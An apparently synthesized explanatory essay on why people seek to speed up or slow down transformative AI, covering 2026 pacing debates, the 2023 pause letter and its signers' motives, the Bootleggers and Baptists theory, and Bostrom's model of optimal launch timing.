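# Why people try to speed up or slow down the arrival of transformative AI, and what their motives predict

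## Who wants AI sooner, who wants it later, and why their motives matter

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. When it arrives depends partly on technical facts and partly on choices, such as how much companies spend on chips, what governments allow, and which models engineers agree to train. Some people try to speed up its arrival, and others try to delay it. Their reasons include hope of a longer life, profit, national rivalry, scientific curiosity, fear of losing control of AI, and worry about jobs. Knowing these reasons helps to predict what people will do next, whether or not they are right.

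Writers also use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most intellectual work as well as people do, and superintelligence, a system far better at it than any person. These differences seldom matter for a study of motives, so "transformative AI" can stand for all three unless a speaker's point depends on them. The singularity is an older name for a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) notes that the word has several meanings. Its author recalls being somewhat embarrassed to mention the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organisation, because the word "singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

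Acceleration means making transformative AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would, and delay means making it arrive later, so progress can be delayed and still be very fast. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer (one of the companies that train the most capable models of their time), put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which counts as a small delay. A unilateral pause is a stop or slowdown by one developer or country, whatever the others do. A coordinated delay is one that several developers or countries agree to and carry out together. That idea dates back at least to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and in 2026 it was usually called "pacing".

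### Expecting, wanting, working for, opposing a rule

People who expect fast AI progress don't always want it, though listeners often assume they do. In November 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario was an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "material risk of AI takeover" within six to twelve months. *AI #194*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reports both forecasts. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay says digital intelligence will almost inevitably surpass ours, but it still favors less government funding for AI research.

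People's work also doesn't always match when they want AI to arrive. Someone with an incurable disease may long for transformative AI next year and do nothing to hasten it. In the laboratories, people often help build AI faster than they would like. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, about employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who think their own companies should stop training new models. ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) similarly criticizes the companies' leaders, who are all "still building" what they say they fear. These people may still be sincere, because they may believe that AI will come whatever they do and that it will go better if careful people build it.

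Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits to racing towards superintelligence. Amodei (2026) makes a narrower admission in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi takes this for an aim, but Amodei is describing an effect of the work.

Opposition to a particular rule is probably the worst guide to what someone wants. Within days of Amodei's second essay, two critics attacked his plan for different reasons. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the essay's proposed law "regulatory capture", saying that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and makers of small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. That objection by itself doesn't show when he thinks AI should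 arrive. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström argued that the voluntary step accompanying the proposal, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones, would hardly slow anyone. He compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop the car.

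People who support restrictions on AI also do not necessarily want it to arrive later. At the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters in ten states answered ballot questions about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that in 44 of the 45 completed counts, they backed new restrictions or turned down a project. The campaigns focused mostly on noise, environmental damage and electricity bills. A resident could vote for all these measures and still hope that AI cures cancer by 2030. Headlines can make it even harder to tell who wants a slowdown. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented a letter from laboratory staff as a call to slow down, while Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, described a request for tools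 to slow AI if needed.

### Who asks for what

The dispute became an election issue in 2026. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of the midterms, reports that groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million on the industry's side. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 9.3% of its market value in a day after the Democrats' victory, as investors feared closer scrutiny of data centres and slower expansion. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) contrasts his remark with polls in which most Americans said AI was moving too fast. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) summarises a Guardian report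 in which Amodei repeats his call to slow down and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues against it. Zvi's *AI #195* lists a protest at Anthropic and a lawsuit against the AI companies. The main demands in early December were as follows.

| Group | Sooner, or no slowdown | Later, or slower | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Huang: "Run as fast as you can" | Amodei: a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Slashdot; Ya Libnan |
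| Laboratory staff | Some: carry on, since the faults are fixable | 1,134 signers: tools with which the US could slow AI; some insiders: no new training | Business Today; Stan |
| Investors and donors | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm: no laws that slow the rollout | A network of Silicon Valley donors: candidates who favour regulation | ynet |
| Governments and legislators | Trump administration: companies that regulate themselves and stay ahead of China | Some Democrats in Congress: a moratorium on new data centres until safeguards are law | NDTV |
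| Campaigners | Leading the Future, a political fund: defeat for legislators who would slow AI | Litigants: court orders that make the companies stop | ynet; Zvi |
| Workers and the public | | 55% to 77% of adults in five US polls: AI is moving too fast or should slow down | Hendrix |
| Academics | | Häggström: a full stop | Häggström |

An empty cell does not mean nobody in the group holds the view. The polls cover all adults, so they are only a rough guide to what workers want.

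Most of these groups are on both sides, and so are some individuals. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on 30 November that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves "people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In an OpenAI memo of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman give the belief that people must keep control of their future as the reason both to go on building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but still asks the industry to slow down. Huang says that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but regards the present fears as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's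 *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

Classifying actors as "fast" or "slow" predicts their behavior badly when they push in both directions, and mixed feelings only partly explain why they do. A company leader can want transformative AI to arrive later for everyone and still want to build it first. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, and eleven days later Amodei suggested that the government should have the authority to block training runs, including Anthropic's. China's government, as ynet describes it, tightly controls algorithms and content while pushing aggressively for AI infrastructure.

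### From a motive to a change of pace

A motive affects the arrival of transformative AI only through a chain of four steps:

1. The motive implies a preferred timing.
2. The person has some power to act on that preference.
3. The act changes the pace.
4. Other people respond.

Suppose a village plans a new school. One councillor has a daughter who starts lessons in two years, and she wants the building open by then. She has a vote and influence over her colleagues, and she persuades them to skip a round of public consultation, so the builders start six months early. Neighbours who lost their chance to object go to court, and a judge stops the work for a year. The school opens six months late, although someone who knew only the councillor's motive would have predicted that she would speed it up.

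Something similar may have happened in American AI politics. According to ynet, citing a Politico investigation, large technology companies used their influence in May 2025 to promote a budget clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. That August, Leading the Future, which ynet says Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI founded, set out with $100 million to deter legislators from slowing the technology. Opponents then built the coalition that outspent it in 2026. This account is a journalist's reconstruction, and other issues also influenced the midterms. In a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, more voters named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement as major factors in their choice than named AI.

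Efforts to speed up or slow down AI can also fail before anyone responds to them. People have very unequal power over the timing, since a chief executive can postpone a training run this afternoon, while a voter gets a say only every couple of years. An act can also achieve its immediate aim without changing when transformative AI arrives. The Center for AI Safety argues that if some states block data centres, companies will build them elsewhere, and engineers can keep improving models without extra computing power. Praveen Agrawal, who heads the bank OakNorth's business in India, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028, and that the risk is mainly to projects planned for later years.

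### People alive now and people who may come later

Whether someone wants AI sooner or later often depends on whose interests they count. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose. If AI arrives ten years later, a man of eighty may die before AI medicine can help him. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes a case for speed on the grounds that people now alive are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them. Bostrom has since modelled the best time to launch from this starting point. The guide adds that once people have a fair chance of very long lives through some other technology, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe, so even someone who cares only about the living should be wary of accepting more risk to get AI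 sooner.

On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, whether or not they come to exist. The catastrophe probability, the chance that launching transformative AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, then usually matters most. If humanity could flourish for another million years, for example, a ten-year delay would give up one part in a hundred thousand of that future, while cutting the catastrophe probability by one percentage point would be worth a thousand times as much. Bostrom therefore judges faster progress in computer hardware to be probably bad on this view, since it brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it with less understanding. He assumes that waiting is fairly safe. One critic, whose objection the guide records, doubts this because we see no trace of other civilisations, which may mean that most of them perish from something that comes before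 AI. If so, a long wait is also dangerous, which weakens the impersonal case for delay.

### Forecasts, agreements and arguments

One practical use of analyzing motives is forecasting the pace of AI development. Extending a trend line assumes that people will keep pushing as hard as they have so far, and their motives affect whether they will. For example, hopes for AI were the main driver of stock-market gains in the year to September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), an AFP report, so many shareholders have reason to resist a slowdown.

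Developers' motives also help predict whether they could agree on a coordinated delay and keep to it. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that this could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September even though this hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. A developer whose only objection to pausing is that uncertainty would probably sign an agreement and keep it if it could check on the others, while a developer that wants above all to win would sign and cheat. ChinaTechNews notes that the White House science adviser has told the laboratories they are free to stop if they think their products are dangerous. That addresses only a unilateral pause, and Altman and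 Amodei are asking for limits that bind their rivals as well.

None of this settles who is right, because a motive does not make an argument true or false. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks in its headline whether the proposal is "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". It could be both, and the safety case would be no stronger or weaker. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture includes the claim that audits and waiting periods cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one. Anyone can check that claim, and its truth does not depend on Amodei's commercial interest or Sacks's place in an administration that wants speed. Motives are more relevant when employees say that their unreleased models are unsafe, because outsiders cannot inspect the models and have to rely on the speakers' word. It is then fair to ask what the speakers stand to gain or lose,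 though the answer changes only how much weight their word deserves.

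## How to find out what moves people

Observers have to infer motives from what people say and do, and some of that evidence is much easier to fake than the rest. The usual kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are public statements, interviews, private documents that come out in court, money and shareholdings, and personal sacrifices. This ranking is rough, because a frank interview can be better evidence than a share register, which lists what people own but not why they bought it.

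### Public statements

A public statement shows what a person is willing to defend in front of others. It usually includes a request, which observers can compare with the reasons given for it, and it makes a later change of course embarrassing. But speakers choose their words for an audience, so the stated reason may be the one that the audience finds most respectable. A chief executive who wants a rule because it would hurt a competitor is unlikely to say so.

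Another weakness of open letters is that most signers endorse a text that somebody else wrote. The best-known example in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the pause letter of 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its reasons included propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation.

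According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. The institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with the letter completely, and that someone had maliciously added false names to the list before publication. A genuine signature therefore shows that the signer thought the letter worth supporting on balance, but it is little evidence of which of the letter's reasons, if any, moved them.

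### What the signers told two interviewers

Interviewers can ask people about their motives directly. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. Both were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the study for a course, and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 emails in all. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 in conversation and the rest through written forms. They lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

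Almost none of the signers interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted a pause was even the right step. Most did not agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told the interviewers he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Inferring his preferred timing from his signature would have given the wrong answer.

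They signed because they wanted attention from three audiences:

- **Developers.** Some signers hoped to give companies an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave them "some cover" and had probably slowed them a little. Perilli doubted that anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, expected nothing from a thousand signatures as such and hoped that they would get regulators to act.
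- **The public.** Baeza-Yates signed despite his objections because famous names would give the letter reach. Another contributor, Joe Kwon, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

The harms they named were mostly closer to hand than human extinction. They traced nearly all of them to one source, which is that companies were releasing models whose inner workings nobody understood. Winfield called this "bad engineering". From there the list goes on to:

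- misinformation and political manipulation
- unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots
- a loss of trust in journalism and other sources
- misuse, from phishing emails and faked kidnapping calls to weapons
- lost jobs, which most interviewees brought up
- badly paid data labelling and content moderation in poorer countries, and the spread of one small group's values around the world
- the concentration of power and wealth in a few companies
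- energy and water use, which very few mentioned

A minority of respondents feared for humanity's survival. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, thought nobody should build AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 if they carry even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind. Every respondent was also hopeful about some part of AI, such as drug discovery, fusion energy or a better understanding of the mind.

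Struckman and Kupiec describe their sample as exceptionally small and admit to "unabashed sampling bias". They heard only from people who had signed, so the study leaves out everyone who disagreed with the letter's caution or with its remedy. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and those people may have had different reasons. Extra emails to MIT signers also tilted the sample towards that university. Will Knight of *Wired*, whose article MIT News summarises, wrote that relatively few of the signers were worried about a looming threat to humanity. His claim fairly describes the 37 who contributed, but it is a guess about the tens of thousands of others who signed.

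The interviewees' accounts may be unreliable for two more reasons. Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that the laboratories would not pause. By then, people who had hoped for a pause in March might have preferred to say they never expected one, or come to believe it. The interviewees also read and approved the study's portrayal of them, which guarded against misquotation but let them remove anything unflattering. Someone who had signed mainly to be seen beside famous colleagues would probably not have said so.

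Even so, the study shows that a good number of serious people signed a call for a pause without expecting one, and for reasons other than those that made headlines. But a sample of 37 volunteers isn't enough to estimate what share of all signers felt the same way.

### Private documents, money and costly acts

Lawsuits sometimes force people to hand over emails, diaries and board minutes. Most of these were written for colleagues, so their writers had less reason to polish them for the public. Their dates can also show whether a reason came before a decision or was added later to justify it. The founding of OpenAI left a court record of this kind. Such documents can still mislead, since lawyers on each side choose the passages that help their client, and executives who expect a lawsuit write with a future judge in mind. A private email may also be an attempt to persuade, since a founder will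 stress ideals when recruiting an idealistic engineer and returns when writing to an investor.

A person's salary and shares show what they stand to gain. These are hard to fake and often predict conduct well. But the causation can run the other way, because people who already believe that AI will transform the world tend to buy shares in AI companies and look for jobs there. It also matters whether someone merely profits from a policy or works to bring it about. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the economist Bruce Yandle draws an example from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and drove up the price of timber. Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its quarterly earnings rose 81%. The profit alone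 could have been luck. But the company also employed biologists to look for owl habitat, though not on its own land, which is stronger evidence that it was working to bring about the restrictions.

People's actions can reveal more than their holdings do. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference they infer from what someone does or pays for rather than from what the person says. The inference is only as good as the observer's knowledge of the person's options. Suppose the head of a laboratory would most like all laboratories to pause, would next prefer that they all carry on, and would least like to pause alone. If the others show no sign of pausing, she will keep building. Her choice reveals that she prefers building to pausing alone, but not whether she would welcome a joint pause, since nobody has offered her one. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the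 pause letter, described the companies in much this way to Struckman and Kupiec, saying that they had no interest in destroying the world but did not trust each other to stop. The Future of Life Institute likewise believed that the laboratories would like a pause and that competition kept them from it.

A costly signal is evidence of sincerity because it is an act that is expensive for anyone who does not mean it. Imagine two engineers who both call their employer's work dangerous. Each would forfeit shares worth $2 million by resigning, and each could then earn an extra $500,000 as a well-known critic. One of them means what she says and would pay $1.8 million to stop taking part. For her, resigning is worth $2.3 million and costs $2 million, so she resigns. Her colleague does not mind the work. Resigning would leave him $1.5 million worse off, so he stays. Because only the sincere engineer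 resigns, her resignation is evidence that she means what she says. If the shares were worth $400,000, both engineers would gain by resigning, and an observer could not tell from their resignations which of them was sincere.

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it is larger than anything an insincere person would gain by being believed. That is hard to judge from outside. A sum that would ruin an engineer is trivial to a billionaire, and a company may delay a product for technical reasons and then present the delay as a sacrifice. Even a large sacrifice shows only that the actor is serious, not which motive they have. Someone who gives up a fortune to leave a laboratory may fear AI, or may have fallen out with the chief executive.

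### Bootleggers and Baptists

Much of the suspicion about motives in AI policy draws on a theory that Yandle first set out in 1983, while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle writes that he went into government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, so that they would stop writing needlessly expensive rules. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew quite a bit. It surprised him even more that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the expensive rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

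Yandle named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists provide a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers provide money. In his 1999 article, Yandle claims that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. He adds that bootleggers can count on Baptists to check that the authorities enforce the law.

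This article also gives a practical way to tell the two apart. Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care more about the principle. A Baptist might back a ban on drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would not, because he wants less competition without any drop in drinking. Yandle's favourite example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required all new coal-fired power stations in the United States to install expensive scrubbers to clean their exhaust, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because a power station that had to pay for scrubbers anyway had less reason to buy clean coal from the west. Yandle also treats rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms as a warning sign.

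In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers, in his account, are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. He expects the bootleggers to win, and cites the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent: reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

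The part about chief executives follows Yandle closely. From it we can predict that the leaders of established laboratories will favour rules that mainly burden smaller rivals and resist rules that would bind themselves. But Andreessen widens the category of bootleggers to include anyone who receives a salary or a grant to study the dangers of AI. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, whereas a safety researcher is paid because people worry, and might well lose her job if a law settled the worry. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs objects to one of its examples, a project at Stanford. He says the project's researchers already worked for the university and found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

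Andreessen also thinks that some people who build AI and warn about it are exaggerating the danger to make their work sound important, and he advises readers to watch their actions and ignore their words. This appeal to revealed preference has the difficulty described above, because a person can build AI and still prefer that everyone stop. He concedes that identifying people and attacking their motives isn't enough, and he also discusses the arguments themselves.

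His method works just as well on people who oppose rules. Yandle observed in 1983 that regulation is a relief for some and a burden for others, so some people also gain when it is removed. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, extends the theory to deregulation and finds the same alliance with different moral arguments. In AI, the Baptists of deregulation are people who sincerely think that delay costs lives or that governments should not control a general-purpose technology. Andreessen uses their kind of argument when he calls developing AI a moral obligation to our children. The bootleggers are investors whose companies would, under regulation, have to pay for audits or wait to release products.

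By that standard, Andreessen could fit both roles. He told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Both a citizen who feared a bad law and an investor who feared an expensive one would give that reason. The technology blog Disconnect sees him as the investor and points out that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it moved on to AI. That history is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat, but the blog's view is only opinion, and a firm that invests in new technology will tend to be enthusiastic about it whether or not its partners are sincere.

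Yandle's point about details would be a better guide. Someone who opposes AI rules on principle should also oppose those that help the companies he has invested in, such as a subsidy for domestic start-ups or a ban on foreign models, while someone protecting an investment will make exceptions for them. Observers can test a laboratory chief who asks for regulation in the same way, by looking at which drafts he supports and which he quietly tries to weaken.

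### One signature, two readings

A single act may reveal little about a person's motives. For example, Elon Musk was among the more than 1,100 people who Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March 2023 had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI. In the same period, he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI and the other leading developers.

Perhaps he signed because he was afraid of AI. He had warned about it publicly since at least 2014 and had signed an earlier open letter on AI research in 2015, so he did not invent the fear in 2023 to suit a new business. On this reading, he wanted everyone to stop, saw that they would not, and decided to have his own laboratory rather than leave the field to people he trusted less. Signing the letter and founding a laboratory are then consistent, just as it is consistent for a laboratory head to welcome a joint pause but refuse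 to pause alone.

Or perhaps he signed because he was behind. The letter's six-month pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A new company with no model could have hired staff, bought chips and trained up to that level without breaking the pause, while OpenAI stood still. Signing would therefore not have held him back, and it might have gained him half a year on OpenAI.

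The letter's terms are weaker evidence for the rivalry reading than they seem, though they fit it rather well. If the Future of Life Institute is right that signers outside the drafting group saw the letter only when asked to sign, Musk did not choose the threshold. The institute also thought six months was too short for others to catch up, though it was answering a question about foreign competitors. According to Fortune, the heads of two other AI companies also signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

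Better evidence would have to come from situations in which fear and rivalry predict different things:

- **Plans with dates on them.** If Musk had already decided to found xAI when he signed, he knew that he might gain from the pause. If the decision came later, the rivalry reading loses much of its force. Emails, company filings and orders for chips could show which it was.
- **A version of the letter that hurt him.** A man who was afraid of AI should also have been willing to sign a letter that barred new companies from entering the field. A man who wanted to catch up would have refused.
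- **Private messages from that month.** Did he write to friends about the danger, or about OpenAI's lead?
- **Conduct after catching up.** Once his own company has models at the frontier, fear predicts that he will go on supporting limits that bind it. Rivalry predicts that his interest in a pause will fade as the gap closes.

The signature alone doesn't show which reading is right, because signing required almost no sacrifice from him under either one. His earlier warnings show that his fear was real, but not that it was why he signed. He may well have had both motives. In that case, a forecaster needs to know which one he acts on when they conflict, and only his later conduct can show that.

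### A short test

Three questions carry over from Musk to anyone else who gives a reason for wanting AI sooner or later.

1. **Does the stated reason predict what the person does when it costs money?** The loss has to be large for that person. Häggström's complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait is in effect that it costs too little to count.
2. **Does it predict what the person does when nobody is watching?** Suppose an executive warns of catastrophe on stage and then, in a meeting that he expects to stay private, cuts the safety team's share of computing power to meet a launch date. The warning did not predict the decision, and the launch date did.
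3. **Does it still predict what the person does when their interests change?** In June 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, credited public pressure. A chairman at Shell, whom Yandle quotes, spoke of promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, and gas stood to gain from limits on carbon. While conviction and profit pointed the same way, nobody could tell them apart. Had gas later become a bad business, Shell's position on climate would have shown which of the two mattered more.

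The second question will often have no answer, since private conduct rarely comes to light without a lawsuit or a leak. A missing answer should make an observer less confident in either direction, but it shouldn't count against the speaker. The answers also come in degrees. A developer may accept a delay of six weeks for the sake of safety and refuse one of six months. Its safety motive is then real but limited, and a forecaster would want to know roughly how long a delay it would accept. It helps to write down what each motive predicts before looking at the conduct, because afterwards it is easy to fit almost any act to the motive one already suspected.

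## Wanting the benefits within one's own lifetime

Some people want transformative AI soon because they hope it will cure ageing and disease, and they want to be alive when it does. Enthusiasts for the singularity said so openly long before AI was a large industry. One example comes from the Extropians email list, a forum for futurists who hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits. In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead asked the list why he should spend time and money on the singularity when it was going to happen anyway. Dan Clemmensen (1999), in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, replied that the singularity was inevitable but its timing was not. He added that it would do little for people who died before it came, and that his reader might be one of them.

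Clemmensen gave two more reasons for haste. He thought humanity was very likely in a race between the singularity and some catastrophe, such as a war, a plague or a comet. He also thought people might be able to influence how the singularity went, although he doubted it. But the hope of influencing it could equally justify delay. Clemmensen wrote that if a good singularity differs from a bad one and people can affect which they get, doing so becomes humanity's last and most important job. Someone who agreed and expected the job to take fifty years might have to give up hope of living to see the result.

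Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the singularity, also hoped to live to see it but acted on that hope differently. He was born in 1948, and in 2005 he forecast the singularity for 2045, when he would be 97. *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), which he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, lays out a plan to use today's medicine to survive until better medicine arrives, and Kurzweil became known for taking a large number of supplements every day. People with this motive can try to speed up AI or delay their own deaths, and most of them have far more control over their own health than over the AI industry. The motive may therefore change their diets and medical spending without affecting the pace of AI. It also has little influence on anyone who expects AI to arrive long after they are dead.

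### Now or never

In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom works out what timing this hope implies. He takes the person-affecting view and asks what would be best for everyone now alive, so his question is broader than one person's wish to survive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will kill him without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, at a rate of 170,000 people a day.

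He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the catastrophe probability, launching raises life expectancy when

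(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%.

The general formula needs four quantities. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, people have 1/m years left on average. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and a successful launch is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which gives

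x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97% threshold comes mainly from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If AI medicine added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 60 and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 67%. Two people who want equally badly to live longer can therefore accept very different risks if one expects a cure for ageing and the other expects better cancer drugs.

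Bostrom adds in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader concluded from this that if a 97% chance that everybody dies is worth taking, then so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, since average life expectancy is the same. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Yet the reader argued that the gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about later generations, because the plan leaves survivors who can have children.

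Bostrom answered that he had shown only that launching raises life expectancy under his assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that his simplest model leaves out how the gains are shared, and that killing people at random might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes were the same. This is a reasonable reply on the ethics of killing, but he also concedes that average life expectancy cannot settle whether to launch, so the 97% figure is weak support for hurrying.

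### How long to wait

In practice nobody has to choose between now and never, because safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. Suppose the catastrophe probability p falls at a steady proportional rate λ. Someone who could launch today considers waiting one more short moment. Per unit of time, three things happen:

- They live through the wait, which is worth 1.
- The risk falls by λp, and a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, so they gain λp/m₁.
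- They may die before the launch, at rate m₀, and lose a prize that is worth (1 − p)/m₁ on average. This costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Waiting pays as long as the two gains together exceed the cost. They are equal when 1 + λp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁. Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

In an appendix, Bostrom derives the same result another way. He writes expected remaining life as a function of the launch date t, sets its derivative to zero and finds t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the risk today and r is his symbol for λ. This t* is exactly the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to p* at rate λ.

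For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, λ is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The table shows how long people with different life expectancies would wait.

| Years left on average | Yearly death rate | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 8 | 12.5% | 54% | none |

A person with eight years left to live would accept up to a 54% risk of catastrophe, so they would not wait if the risk were 50%. Someone with 40 years left would wait for most of a decade, then accept a risk of almost one in five.

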